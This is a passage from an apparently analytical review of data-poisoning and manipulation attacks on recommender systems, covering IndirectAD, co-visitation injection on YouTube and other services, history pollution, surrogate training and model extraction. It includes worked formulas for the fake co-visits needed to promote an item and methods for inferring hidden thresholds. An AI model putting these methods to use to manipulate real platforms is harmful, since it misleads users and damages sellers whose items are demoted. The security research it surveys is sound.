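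Tang and colleagues tested how a place's popularity affects an attack that promotes it. They used 1% fake users to promote sets of five places in check-in data from Gowalla, and counted a hit if any of the five appeared in a person's top 50. The attacker had the check-in data and designed the fake users on one model. The researchers then tested these fake users on that model and five others. The table shows three of the six models.

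| Model under attack | Popular places (top 5%), before and after | Unpopular places (bottom half), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Same type as the surrogate | 10.1% → 14.1% | 0.05% → 1.8% |
| Mult-VAE, a neural network | 9.6% → 16.8% | 0.25% → 1.1% |
| Neural collaborative filtering, another neural network | 11.8% → 12.5% | 0.18% → 1.8% |

On the surrogate's own type of model, viewers increased 37-fold for the unpopular places and 1.4-fold for the popular ones, but the popular places gained more than twice as many additional viewers. They also gained more on every other model except neural collaborative filtering. Tang and colleagues suggest that unpopular items have embeddings far from those of most users. The formula for matrix factorisation implies that fake ratings move an item's embedding more easily when the item has few genuine ratings, but that embedding may have to move much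 further. Sellers of new products have more reason to cheat than sellers of popular ones, but these results suggest they would usually gain fewer viewers by doing so.

### IndirectAD and the trigger item

In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to lower the poisoning ratio further. They argue that people underestimate poisoning because earlier attacks typically needed fake users equal to at least 1% of the genuine ones. That overstates the earlier requirement, since Fang, Gong and Liu had already reached 6.4% of Yelp users with a ratio of 0.3%, although their attacker knew the whole system.

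IndirectAD promotes one item through a second, called the trigger. Suppose an attacker wants to show the tent review to people who mostly watch music lessons. It may be easier to get those people to see a trigger video about playing the guitar round a campfire. The attacker uses fake viewers to promote the guitar video and has them watch the tent review as well. The model learns to associate the two videos, and the tent review gains some of the guitar video's new exposure.

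The attacker first trains a surrogate on whatever data are available. For every possible trigger, a program then simulates one round of an attack that promotes it, and measures how far the attack's loss falls. (The loss is lower when more of the target group would see the item.) The attacker chooses the item with the largest fall, which need not be the one that is most popular already. Every fake user in the standard attack interacts with both the trigger and the target, and the program optimises the remaining fillers to minimise a combined loss:

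C = α × (loss for the target) + (1 − α) × (loss for the trigger)

The weight α sets the balance between the two items. Mao and colleagues normally use 0.5 and found that values from 0.1 to 0.9 gave similar results.

The revised version of the paper gives its main results for a dataset of Amazon book reviews. When the attacker aimed at a group of people with similar tastes, the target book reached an HR@20 of 1.14% with 0.1% fake users and 0.38% with 0.05%. The attack by Tang and colleagues, which Mao and colleagues used for comparison, achieved an HR@20 of zero at both levels.

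These percentages represent very few people. At 0.05% the attack used five fake users, so the dataset had about 10,000 genuine ones. The target group was one of ten clusters, and the two hit ratios exactly match 12 and 4 hits among 1,050 people. In the tests that varied α, the hit ratio stayed at around 1%, but the target book's average position among all the books was still about 19,650th. The attack had put the book in a few people's lists, but it still ranked too low for nearly everyone else to see it.

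IndirectAD's advantage over the older attack also shrinks when the target users are chosen at random, since they have less in common. In repeated tests at 0.05%, the standard version of IndirectAD reached 0.19% (±0.05 points) and the older attack reached 0.15% (±0.03 points), a difference smaller than the variation between runs. A looser version, in which only 70% of the fake users interacted with both items, did better, at 0.27%.

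Mao and colleagues describe IndirectAD as a black-box attack because the attacker doesn't know the model. But in the tests that gave these figures, the surrogate was the same type of model as the target, which makes the attacker's task easier. Mao and colleagues also report gains against two other types of model, but they caution that their results are not direct evidence about large commercial platforms, where an attacker would face further obstacles such as fraud detection and the cost of accounts.

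### What the attackers are assumed to know

The table below lists the main tests. The word in brackets after each assumption shows whether an outsider to a platform such as YouTube or Taobao could meet it.

| Test | Fake and genuine users | Data the attacker has | Knowledge of the model | Hit ratio after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack, as tested by Fang and colleagues in 2018 | 51 and 5,073 | Typical ratings of each item (partly) | None (yes) | 3.2% (top 10) |
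| Fang and colleagues, 2018, known model | 51 and 5,073 | All ratings (no) | Type and settings (no) | 5.8% (top 10) |
| Fang and colleagues, 2018, unknown model | 51 and 5,073 | All ratings (no) | None (yes) | 41.6% (top 10) |
| Fang and colleagues, 2020 | 58 and 11,534 | All ratings (no) | Type and settings (no) | 22.6% (top 10) |
| Tang and colleagues, unpopular places, different models | 131 and 13,100 | All check-ins (no) | None (yes) | 1.1–1.9% (top 50) |
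| Huang and colleagues, larger MovieLens set | 302 and 6,040 | All ratings (no) | Type and settings (no) | 1.0% |
| Mao and colleagues, similar users | 5 and about 10,000 | Part of the data (partly) | None in theory, but the surrogate was of the same type (partly) | 0.4% of the target group (top 20) |

The assumption about data is the hardest to meet. Huang and colleagues defend it by noting that anyone can collect the public ratings on Amazon and Yelp. That is reasonable for a recommender that learns only from public reviews. But a shop's recommender may also learn from private clicks and purchases, and an outsider could then see at most part of the data.

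Not knowing the target model seems to matter less in these tests, since fake users designed for one model often worked on another. But the models tested were much more alike than a small surrogate and a large company's system would be. Most learned embeddings from a single table of users and items, and none generated semantic IDs.

Anyone could open five fake accounts, and a determined person could open 51, but keeping the same ratio of fake to real users would be harder on a service with hundreds of millions of users. In their main tests, the researchers also added all of the fake data directly to the training set and measured the hit ratio on the model's own list, so the attacks faced neither fraud filters nor later ranking stages.

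## Experiments on live services, from YouTube to eBay

Unlike in the laboratory, an attacker on a live service has to submit fake data through the website and can see only the resulting recommendations. Few teams have published tests under these conditions. The three tests most relevant to attacks appeared in 2013, 2017 and 2019, and covered YouTube, Amazon, eBay, Yelp, LinkedIn, Taobao and a Chinese app store.

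### Changing one person's history

In *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) changed what YouTube, Google search and Amazon showed to individual people. They used cross-site request forgery, in which a web page sends hidden requests from the victim's browser.

On YouTube at the time, the list beside a video held 20 to 40 suggestions, two of which depended on the viewer's history. The researchers found "seed" videos that led YouTube to recommend their target videos, and added the seeds to the victim's history. They tried this on new accounts for 100 of the 2,000 most-subscribed channels, with 25 target videos from each. It worked for all 100 channels. The targets took both personalised places beside all 114 test videos.

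The team also uploaded two short videos of its own and asked volunteers to watch one after the other. YouTube linked the two after fewer than 70 views of each. When the researchers added one of these videos to a new account's history, the other was the top recommendation beside 80 of the 114 test videos.

People with real viewing histories were harder to influence. Of 22 volunteers, 14 (64%) saw a target beside each of three videos that they chose to watch. Among the ten volunteers who shared their histories, accounts with longer histories were generally more resistant. One exception was an account with almost 3,500 past views, on which the attack worked nearly 80% of the time.

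Xing and colleagues added search terms to people's Google search histories to raise chosen web pages in later results. A few recent terms moved up 371 of 846 pages that were already on the first page of results (44%) and brought 358 of 1,290 lower-ranked pages onto the first page (28%). The effect lasted only ten minutes or four searches, whichever came first. The team then tried for a lasting effect with 25 terms, which moved up 17% of first-page results but brought fewer than 1% of lower-ranked pages onto the first page.

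False product views and searches put best-selling products on Amazon's home page in about 78% of attempts. Products that sold less were harder to promote, probably because few customers had bought them together with anything else. The rate for gift cards was only 5%, because Amazon tended to show its own cards instead.

This kind of attack is hard to scale because each victim has to open the attacker's page, usually while signed in to the service. Xing and colleagues point out that a busy page could reach many people, but they also describe a simple defence, in which the service accepts only requests that carry a token from its own pages. The effect on the victim can also fade. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi et al. (2024) found that when a viewer of partisan videos switches to moderate ones, YouTube's sidebar stops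 reflecting the old preference within about 30 videos, while the home page changes more slowly.

Later researchers have altered watch histories for the user's benefit. Zhang, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *A Utility-Preserving Obfuscation Approach for YouTube Recommendations*, added decoy videos to hide people's interests from YouTube. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, tested whether such changes affect what people watch. With participants' consent, a browser extension played a news video in the background every ten minutes for two weeks. News rose from 7.9% to 16.4% of recommendations to the 430 people in the treatment group, but stayed at about 8% in a control group.

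In the week after the extension stopped playing videos, news still made up 19.0% of recommendations, and its share of what participants watched was 8.7%, up from 4.5% at the start. This is good evidence that changing a person's history can change her behaviour as well as her recommendations. However, the experiment promoted a whole category with thousands of videos, which is easier than promoting a single video.

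### Attacking the lists that everyone sees

Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed", which depend mainly on the item being viewed. For example, an attacker who gets a tent review into the list beside a popular stove review can reach everyone who watches the stove review without finding them one by one.

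These lists relied on co-visitation, which means that the same user visits two items in one session. According to Yang and colleagues, YouTube scored each pair of videos with a formula that Google's engineers had published in 2010:

sᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / (wᵢ × wⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the number of co-visits to videos i and j, and wᵢ and wⱼ are the total visits to each. Dividing by the totals stops very popular videos from appearing beside every other video. The system then listed the videos with the highest scores, leaving out any with total visits below a threshold.

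Suppose an attacker wants the tent review to appear beside the stove review, which is the anchor item. The tent review has 1,000 visits and no co-visits with the anchor. The last place in the anchor's list belongs to a lantern review with 2,000 visits, 100 of them shared with the anchor. If the anchor has a visits and the attacker adds m fake co-visits, the scores become:

- Tent review: m / ((a + m) × (1,000 + m))
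- Lantern review: 100 / ((a + m) × 2,000)

Both scores contain the anchor's visits, a + m, so these cancel out. The tent review scores higher if m / (1,000 + m) is greater than 100 / 2,000, or 5%. So m must exceed 50 / 0.95, or about 52.6, which means the attacker needs 53 fake co-visits. If the tent review already had 100,000 visits, the attacker would need 5,264, because the fake co-visits must exceed 5% of a much larger total.

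For a video with no visits, a single fake co-visit would be enough, since all of its visits would then be shared with the anchor. Only the popularity threshold prevents this. With the threshold of 500 that Yang and colleagues used in their simulations, the attacker would need 500 visits. *Estimating Attention Flow in Online Video Networks* (2019) explains that counting shared views works poorly for new and little-watched videos, so a threshold also makes sense for ordinary recommendations.

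This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the catalogue or the number of users. If the service grew tenfold and the lantern review had 20,000 visits, 1,000 of them shared with the anchor, the share would still be 5% and the tent review would still need only 53 fake co-visits. A large audience therefore doesn't by itself protect lists of this kind. Taobao's product graph, which also links items that customers visit close together, raises a similar issue.

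The formula does limit how many lists one item can enter. If each visit to the tent review counts towards a co-visit with only one anchor, its shares across all anchors can't add up to more than 100%, so it could beat a rival with a 5% share on at most 19 anchors. It could enter hundreds of lists only where the rivals' shares are much smaller. The paper's attack plan calculates the effort required for each anchor separately, which leaves out this limit.

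Amazon's published method divides by the square root of wᵢ × wⱼ instead. With the same figures, the tent review would need 74 fake co-visits if it started with 1,000 visits and 710 if it started with 100,000. Promoting a popular item would take far fewer fake co-visits under this version, but promoting a new item would take six instead of one.

### What the attacker has to estimate

An outsider who wants to use the formula has to find the numbers that go into it. Yang and colleagues considered attackers with three levels of knowledge:

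| Knowledge | What the attacker has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | All visit and co-visit counts, and the popularity threshold | An insider |
| Medium | Public recommendation lists and view counts | An outsider on YouTube |
| Low | Public recommendation lists only | An outsider on eBay or Amazon |

With medium knowledge, the attacker can estimate the threshold from the least-viewed video on any list. The attacker can also learn about the hidden scores from the order of a list, since each item must score at least as high as the one below it. With low knowledge, the attacker also has to guess each item's visits from data such as its number of reviews, then adjust the guesses after seeing which attempts succeed.

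The researchers compared the three levels of attacker knowledge on an artificial service with 100,000 items, where the attacker could add 5,000 fake co-visits. They measured how much the attack raised the chance that a random visitor would see the target in a list. An attacker with low knowledge achieved almost a third of an insider's increase, which was itself small, at no more than about 0.2 percentage points. Secrecy reduced the damage in this simulation, but an attacker could still succeed using only the public lists.

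### Three weeks on YouTube

For the live tests, Yang and colleagues used one eight-core server that opened pairs of pages automatically, with general precautions to make the visits look unrelated. They spent about a week estimating the missing numbers and three weeks attacking. On each service they picked 20 items to promote and 20 to demote. They demoted an item by promoting the items just below it until those pushed it off the list, which took more fake visits than promoting an item.

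The team collected information on about 100,000 YouTube videos and chose anchors that were on a similar subject to the target and had 500 to 10,000 views. More popular anchors would have needed more computing power than the team had. The server made about 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours and played each video for about three minutes so that YouTube would be more likely to count the view. Every 12 hours, the program checked the lists and replaced anchors on which the attack kept failing. Changes took 24 to 48 hours to appear.

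By the end, each promoted video appeared beside more than 200 anchors on average, and more than half of the anchors the program selected showed it among their top nine suggestions.

It is unclear how many fake co-visits each successful anchor took. At 2,400 every 12 hours, the server would have made about 100,000 in three weeks, but Yang and colleagues don't say whether this rate was for each target or for all of them together. A successful anchor took up to about 500 fake co-visits if the rate was for each target, or up to about 25 if it was the total, and a small business could produce either number.

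The benefit to the attacker is harder to judge. The anchors beside each promoted video had more than 600,000 views in total, but most of those came before the attack. The number of people who saw the target depends on how many watched the anchors afterwards, which Yang and colleagues didn't measure, and an anchor with 3,000 lifetime views may get very few more. They didn't count clicks on the target either. They also report no comparison with similar videos they left alone, so some targets may have entered lists by chance, though chance is unlikely to explain an average of more than 200 lists.

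A small gain in visibility can sometimes lead to a larger one. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports that adding upvotes to randomly chosen Reddit posts raised their final scores, largely because more people saw them. But Reddit ranked posts by votes, and nobody has shown that the promoted YouTube videos gained genuine viewers in the same way.

In a smaller test of personal recommendations, the researchers created 25 accounts to serve as victims and had each watch up to 100 random videos. Knowing only which videos and channels the accounts had publicly liked or subscribed to, the team added fake co-visits between those videos and a target. The more it added, the more accounts saw the target among their top ten recommendations. Unlike the 2013 attack, this one didn't alter the victims' own histories, but the victims were new accounts with little history to outweigh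 the false links.

### Four other services

The same method worked less well elsewhere, for reasons that differed from site to site.

| Service | Places that counted in each list | Result of promotion | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 9 | Over 200 anchors per target | Popular anchors cost more |
| eBay | 5 | Fewer anchors and a lower success rate than YouTube | Hidden view counts, less weight for anonymous visits |
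| Amazon | 4 | Fewer than 200 anchors per target | The list disappeared when an item sold well |
| Yelp | 3 | Over 20 restaurants per target | Few suitable anchors, and some places that never changed |
| LinkedIn | Not stated | About 15 more lists per target | Accounts needed detailed personal information |

On eBay, visits from registered users counted far more than anonymous visits, so the team had to open ten accounts by hand. It also had to guess how many people had viewed each product, and it wasted fake visits on anchors that were too hard to attack. Sold-out products disappeared from the lists, so the researchers used only products with a steady supply.

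On Amazon, the list that the team could attack appeared only beside products with fewer than about five recent sales, so a seller whose attack succeeded would mostly have reached shoppers looking at products that few people bought. When a product sold more, Amazon replaced the list with one based on purchases, which an attacker could influence only by buying things. The researchers left out products whose lists were replaced, so their results overstate how long a promotion would last.

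Yelp recommended only restaurants in the same city, which left fewer anchors to choose from. Some restaurants kept their places in the lists whatever Yang and colleagues did. The team suspected that these were paid placements, or that Yelp also used evidence such as reviews. On LinkedIn, where the items are people's profiles, the team used five real users' accounts and a pool of about 1,200 people.

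These obstacles had little to do with the services' size. YouTube had by far the largest audience of the five, yet it was the easiest to attack, partly because it published its view counts and counted anonymous views.

### Defences

Yang and colleagues simulated one defence, showing view counts as ranges. In their example, a site could label a video with 3,827 views "3500+" or "2000+". Ranges 2,000 views wide reduced the effect of an attack by about 40%, and an attacker with medium knowledge then did about as well as one with low knowledge. The team didn't test this on a live service, and an attacker could still learn from watching the lists change.

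The researchers also suggested giving more weight to registered users, limiting how often one account can link the same two items, and looking for unpopular items that suddenly gain many co-visits. They further suggested showing visitors a CAPTCHA when one IP address makes too many requests, which none of the five services did during the tests. CAPTCHAs slow an attacker down, but people can be hired to solve them. The researchers couldn't test whether a service would detect a sudden rise in co-visits, because they had no access to its records.

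### A second round of tests in 2019

In *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019) considered an attacker who controls a Wi-Fi hotspot or another point on the network. The attacker can alter unencrypted web pages in transit so that readers' browsers secretly open chosen items on other sites. These false visits come from real people's devices and accounts, but the attack fails on encrypted pages.

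The researchers did not do this to members of the public. They used a private router and their own accounts for some tests, and ordinary scripts for the rest. For each target, they chose one anchor with similar features, such as title and number of views, and checked that the target was not yet in the anchor's list. Most of the tests lasted a week. The table shows how often the target then appeared beside its anchor.

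| Service | In the list that everyone sees | In the list that the attacking accounts see |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 7 of 100 | 68% on average over nine accounts |
| 360 App Market (China) | 41 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Taobao | 15 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Yelp | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

The attack's 7% success rate on YouTube is far below the rate of more than half reported in 2017, but the two tests used very different anchors. Anchors in the later study averaged 2.4 million views, while those in the earlier one had at most 10,000. The seven anchors on which the later attack succeeded averaged only 75,700. That attack was also slow, with two minutes of viewing for each video and a pause of about a minute between sessions. If the sessions for a pair ran one after another, they would have produced about 2,000 fake co-visits in a week. Under the old formula, a target with a million views would need more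 than 52,000 to beat a 5% rival. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that YouTube detected some of the fake visits, but their test can't separate the effect of detection from that of popularity.

In another test, nine accounts liked both videos in each of 100 pairs and posted a short comment on them. Fifteen targets then appeared in the lists that everyone sees. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that likes and comments are powerful, but the anchors in the successful pairs had 3 million views on average, and nine extra likes would be a tiny addition. YouTube's lists also change without any attack, and the study had no comparison group of untouched pairs, so ordinary changes could explain some of the 15 successes and some of the seven in the earlier test.

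The results for 360 App Market are much harder to attribute to chance. The attack succeeded on 82% of anchors in the public lists, mostly within two days. The successful anchors averaged 14 million downloads, so a large audience did not protect this service.

Taobao, which also has to deal with commercial click fraud, fell in between. The 15 anchors on which the attack succeeded had sold less than one unit each on average, so few shoppers would have seen the result. When the team instead added products to an account's history, none of its 50 targets reached that account's home page. On Yelp, the attack failed completely in the public lists, although Yang and colleagues had reported success there two years earlier. Neither study establishes whether the difference came from a change in Yelp's system or from the researchers' choice of restaurants.

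### How far the results still apply

Yang and colleagues noted that Google had recently described a new deep-learning recommender for YouTube, and said it was unclear whether their attack would work on it. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (2026) describes the model that now produces the list beside a video, which makes several predictions at once, including whether a viewer will like a video or subscribe to its channel. The current video is still its main signal. Fake viewers might still lead such a model to connect two videos, but an attacker can no longer use a short formula to work out how much effort the attack would take, and the connection may not be enough if the model predicts that viewers will dislike the target.

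No later study appears to have tested whether an outsider can promote a chosen item to all users of a live recommender. The closest is *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (2021), in which researchers changed the order of image search results on JD, a Chinese online shop, by slightly altering the photograph used for the search. The attack affected only searches with the altered photograph and added nothing to JD's training data.

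Newer studies of fake users, including Mao and colleagues' study of the IndirectAD attack, were run only in the laboratory. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) tests fake users controlled by a language model, and acknowledges that offline experiments can't directly simulate which items a service would show. The researchers assumed instead that popular items get more exposure. The evidence from live services on item promotion is therefore at least seven years old, and none of it comes from the generative recommenders that companies have since introduced.

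### The ethics of live tests

One reason for the gap is that such experiments affect people who never agreed to take part. Xing and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using new accounts and volunteers. They could do this because their attack changed only the victim's own recommendations. An attack on lists that everyone sees can't be tested on a live service without changing those lists for everyone.

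Yang and colleagues wrote that they knew of no way to get their results without some effect on the real services. They kept the attacks small, reported them to the companies and confirmed that the study was exempt from ethics board review. They described the risks as a few altered counts for the companies and some unwanted recommendations for users. That description leaves out the risk to the owners of the items they demoted. On Yelp, the team tried to remove 20 randomly chosen restaurants from the lists where customers might have found them, and on LinkedIn it did the same to people's profiles.

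Zhang and colleagues decided not to post fake reviews on Yelp because the reviews could mislead people. But their anonymous tests still altered the public lists on three services.

Researchers have two main ways to avoid affecting bystanders. They can change the feeds of people who consent, as Yu and colleagues did, but this doesn't show whether fake accounts can influence strangers' recommendations. They can also build an imitation of the platform, but *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) warns that such copies generally fail to reproduce people's real experience online, so the findings may not carry over to the real platform.

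The platform's owner could run a better test by adding fake users to a copy of its data and training a model on that copy. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) says that companies experiment on their services all the time but rarely let academics do so. The most notable exception was a partnership with Meta around the 2020 US election, which studied how Facebook's and Instagram's feeds affected political attitudes. It did not study how outsiders might manipulate the feeds.

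## What an outsider can learn about the model and its data

The 2017 experiment on YouTube is evidence against a strong version of the first premise, that secrecy stops outsiders from working out which fake interactions would help them. The researchers succeeded with public lists and view counts, but they also had a formula that Google had published. A modern recommender has no short formula to publish, so an attacker now has to find a substitute for the hidden model, the hidden data or both.

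### Hidden and public information

| What the company keeps to itself | Closest public evidence | What that evidence leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of views, clicks and purchases | Reviews, ratings and view counts | People who watched or bought without leaving a review |
| The model's inputs and structure | Company papers and released code | Current settings and changes since publication |
| The model's learned parameters | Lists of recommendations | Scores, and items that narrowly missed the list |
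| Thresholds, such as a minimum number of views | The least popular items in the lists | Thresholds that combine several measures |
| Experiments in progress | Differences between accounts' feeds | Which version of the system each account gets |

Companies publish many details of their designs. Kuaishou's technical reports, for example, describe its model's inputs, how it builds semantic IDs and how it rewards different kinds of view. But to calculate the effect of a fake user, an attacker also needs the real users' histories, or data close to them.

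Large services test several versions of a recommender at once on different groups of users, which makes what an outsider sees harder to interpret. If an attacker's item appears in one account's feed but not in another's, the cause may be a difference in the accounts' histories or in the versions they are getting.

### Crawling public ratings

A crawler is a program that visits web pages in turn and records what it finds. In *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, Aiolli, Conti and colleagues simulated crawlers on seven public datasets, ranging from the film site FilmTrust, with 1,507 users, to Netflix, with 480,188. An item's page revealed everyone who had rated the item, and a user's page revealed all of that user's ratings.

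They measured what share of a user's nearest neighbours, the people with the most similar ratings, they could identify from the crawled data. Some recommenders suggest to each person what their neighbours liked. If a user has ten nearest neighbours in the full data and seven of them can be identified from the crawled data, the score is 70%. The scores reached up to 90% on a small dataset and up to 65% on a mid-size one.

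The crawlers visited only 1% of the pages on the smallest sites and 0.01% on Netflix, or about 50 pages. But the simulation revealed all of a film's ratings in one visit, and the average Netflix film had more than 5,600. A real shop would spread them over many pages, and it might answer a crawler with CAPTCHAs or block its address. The results also varied a lot and were averages over only five users. On the MovieLens dataset with a million ratings, the crawler visited about ten pages and found fewer than 10% of a user's neighbours.

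Aiolli and colleagues then used crawled data to design fake users. They let the crawler visit 0.5% of the pages, used older attack designs such as the random and bandwagon attacks, and added one fake user for every 20 genuine ones. On FilmTrust, the attacks put a fairly popular film into people's top tens unless the crawler had picked its pages at random. On the other datasets, the attacks mostly failed. The fake users typically raised the target's predicted rating by about one point, which was rarely enough to put it in anyone's top ten. Aiolli and colleagues concluded that crawling gives competitors useful information but usually not enough to attack a large system effectively.

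Secrecy does not explain all of this failure. On BookCrossing, a set of book ratings by 1,891 people, the attacks failed even when the attacker had every rating. The old attack methods also make little use of data, so a more sophisticated one might have done better with the same crawl. However, the simulated recommender learned only from ratings that a crawler could see, while a real shop's may also learn from data that a crawler cannot see.

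### Training a stand-in

Instead of collecting a company's data for its own sake, an attacker can use whatever is available to train a surrogate and design the attack on that. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation*, did this with a system called LOKI. They replaced the hidden recommender with a simulator made of several common models and combined the models' rankings:

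score(i) = −(1/M) × Σₘ wₘ × rankₘ(i)

Here M is the number of models, rankₘ(i) is item i's place in model m's list, and wₘ is the weight the attacker gives that model. If two models, each with a weight of 1, rank a tent third and seventh, its score is −5. A lantern that is fourth in both lists scores −4, so it ranks above the tent.

A program then learns by trial and error which sequences of items the fake users should visit. It can run unlimited trials without querying the real service, because its feedback comes from the simulator. The attacker hopes that fake users that work against several different models will also work against the hidden one.

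LOKI was tested on data from 22,363 people who had reviewed beauty products on Amazon. The test covered only 20 target products and 20 target users, or 400 possible pairs. With 671 fake users (3%), each making 15 visits or ratings, the product reached the user's top ten in about 5.5% of the pairs (about 22) against one type of model. Across two types of model, this kind of attack did on average more than eight times as well as the best crude method.

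The researchers did not compare LOKI with an attack designed on the hidden model itself, so the results don't show how much effectiveness it lost in transfer. It is also unclear whether the simulator included a model of the same type as the hidden one. The larger problem is that the attacker, though denied access to the model, has every user's full history, which is harder for an outsider to get than knowledge of the model.

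An attacker who lacks a service's user histories might use those of a similar service. Agate, Lo Re and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Poisoning Attacks on Recommender Systems via PPO*, tried this with film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix. They trained a simple surrogate on one platform's data, then slightly altered real users' profiles from it to make fake users for the other. With 3% fake users, the target film reached the top ten for about 25% of people on a neural-network recommender. This is strong evidence that an attack can transfer between two film sites whose catalogues overlap. But Netflix had released its ratings for a public competition, whereas an attacker who wanted to use eBay's purchase histories against Amazon would first have to obtain them.

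### Reverse Attack

*Reverse Attack* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method in which the attacker only reads recommendation lists and starts without the model or any user histories. If a shop shows a lantern on a tent's page, its recommender presumably treats the two as related, and thousands of such lists give a rough map of which items it treats as related.

The surrogate turns this map into embeddings. Take a tent i, a lantern j that the shop recommends beside it, and a piano stool k that it doesn't. A basic version of the training penalty is:

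loss = max(0, m + d(i,j)² − d(i,k)²)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a safety margin. If m is 1, d(i,j)² is 2 and d(i,k)² is 2.5, the loss is 0.5. Training moves the embeddings until the piano stool's squared distance from the tent exceeds its squared distance from the lantern by at least 1, which makes the loss zero. The full version also accounts for ranking order and the angle between embeddings.

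The attacker then works out how the embeddings would have to move to bring the target close to many other items. The attacker estimates which pairs of items people would need to visit together more often to cause that shift, and has the fake users visit those pairs.

Zhang and colleagues read lists from four live services: Amazon, Airbnb, the Chinese music service NetEase Music and the film site MovieLens. They made fewer than four requests a minute. Even at four a minute, opening a page for each of the 50,000 products in their general Amazon sample would take almost nine days. The table shows how closely the surrogate reproduced the real lists.

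| Service | Items collected | Share of the real list reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, all products | 50,000 | 74% of the top ten |
| Amazon, books | 50,000 | 80% of the top ten |
| Airbnb, Manhattan | 5,000 | 97% of the top ten |
| NetEase Music | 10,000 | 81% of the top five |
| MovieLens | 5,000 | 79% of the top ten |

The surrogate predicted 74% of Amazon's recommendations for the test products, but the researchers chose those products from the general sample, which covered about 0.014% of the 350 million products on the site. The surrogate had therefore probably seen many of the lists it reproduced, and it had not learned to predict recommendations at that rate for the rest of the catalogue.

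An attacker may not need the rest of the catalogue. Zhang and colleagues note that a seller usually cares about one small category, and they found that 77% of Amazon's subcategories had fewer than 10,000 products. At four requests a minute, a crawler could open 10,000 product pages in under two days. This is a good argument against relying on secrecy, since a company can't hide the lists it shows to customers.

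The researchers in this study read lists from live services but, for ethical reasons, added fake users only to nine public datasets on their own computer. One of the largest, a set of Amazon book ratings, had about 8 million users. Adding about 8,000 fake users (0.1% of that number) produced a hit ratio of 6.2% on a simple recommender, compared with 1.6% for a random attack of the same size.

The tests on Amazon's digital music ratings, from 478,235 users, show how much less effective the attack is when it works from lists alone. The figures below are top-ten hit ratios on one matrix-factorisation recommender.

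| Attack | What the attacker knows | 1% fake users | 3% fake users | 5% fake users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fillers | Basic item statistics | 0.9% | 2.0% | 8.7% |
| Popular fillers (bandwagon) | Which items are popular | 1.3% | 5.7% | 20.0% |
| Reverse Attack | Recommendation lists | 4.3% | 16.9% | 35.9% |
| Best attack with full knowledge | All ratings and the model | 7.7% | 22.4% | 47.8% |

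With 1% fake users, Reverse Attack lost 44% of the effect that full knowledge would have given. With 3% or 5%, it lost about 25%. On the same data, it lost about half the effect against the other two matrix-factorisation models with 1% fake users. These losses matter, but an attacker with half of an insider's effect may still make a profit.

Collecting the recommendation lists could take more fake accounts than the attack itself. For each public dataset, the researchers gathered 100,000 samples by a method in which an attacker rates some items from fake accounts and records the resulting recommendations. In one test, 100 fake users were then enough for a hit ratio of 43% in the blues category, which had 6,772 users. If every sample came from a separate account, as the method's description implies, the attacker would need a thousand times as many accounts to study the recommender as to attack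 it. An attacker can collect lists from public product pages without these accounts, but not lists from personal feeds.

The models were also much simpler than those in large services. The most elaborate test added the genre of each film or book to a neural network's inputs. None of the nine recommenders had a separate ranking stage or used semantic IDs.

### Copying the model from its answers

Model extraction gives an attacker more than a map of related items. The attacker submits many invented histories to the hidden recommender, records the list it returns for each and trains a copy to return the same lists. In *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) build each history one item at a time. They start with a random item, request recommendations, add one of the recommended items to the history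 and repeat.

Their innovation is to use each item's exact position in the list. The item in place j gets a value v(j) = α^(j−1), and a second formula turns the values into shares that add up to 1:

p(j) = exp(v(j)/τ) / Σₜ exp(v(t)/τ)

With their settings, α = 0.97 and τ = 0.5, the first item's share is about 1.6 times the tenth item's. The copy learns to match these shares and to put the items in the right order.

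The researchers tested this on three types of model and three datasets, and measured what share of the hidden model's top ten recommendations also appeared in the copy's top ten.

| Dataset | Items | Agreement on the top ten | Agreement on the first item |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | About 3,700 | 63–76% | 41–60% |
| Steam (video games) | 13,046 | 72–78% | 74–76% |
| Amazon beauty products | 54,542 | 36–47% | 35–44% |

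The Steam dataset had by far the most users, at 334,542, yet models trained on it were the easiest to copy. The Amazon dataset had only 40,226 users but the largest catalogue and the least data about each product, and copies of its models got more than half of the top ten recommendations wrong. This suggests that a large catalogue of rarely chosen items protects a model better than having many users does. Large video and shopping services have far bigger catalogues than any of these datasets.

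The study calls the number of queries "limited" but gives no figure, so the effort needed to copy the model is unknown. A laboratory model also returns recommendations for any history the attacker types in, whereas on a video app an account must actually watch the videos. Suppose an attacker wants 5,000 histories of 50 videos each and watches each video for three minutes. A hundred accounts working in parallel could finish in just over five days, if they could clear their histories between runs. Seeing enough of the catalogue is a bigger obstacle than time. If the app returned 20 videos after each view, the attacker would see at most 5 million different videos, or 0.5% of a catalogue of one billion.

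Even a good copy of the model is of limited use for data poisoning, because it predicts how the recommender behaves now but not how its parameters would change after training on fake data. Two models that currently produce the same outputs can change differently when trained on data from the same fake users.

Copies are better suited to attacks that pollute one person's history, because such attacks leave the model unchanged. Zhang and colleagues used theirs this way. They added ten films to each polluted MovieLens history and two items to each history in the other datasets, and reported success rates of 93–98% in some tests against hidden models. But their method chose the added items partly from historical logs of which items people visit together, although their attacker is supposed to have no access to the training data.

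### X's published code

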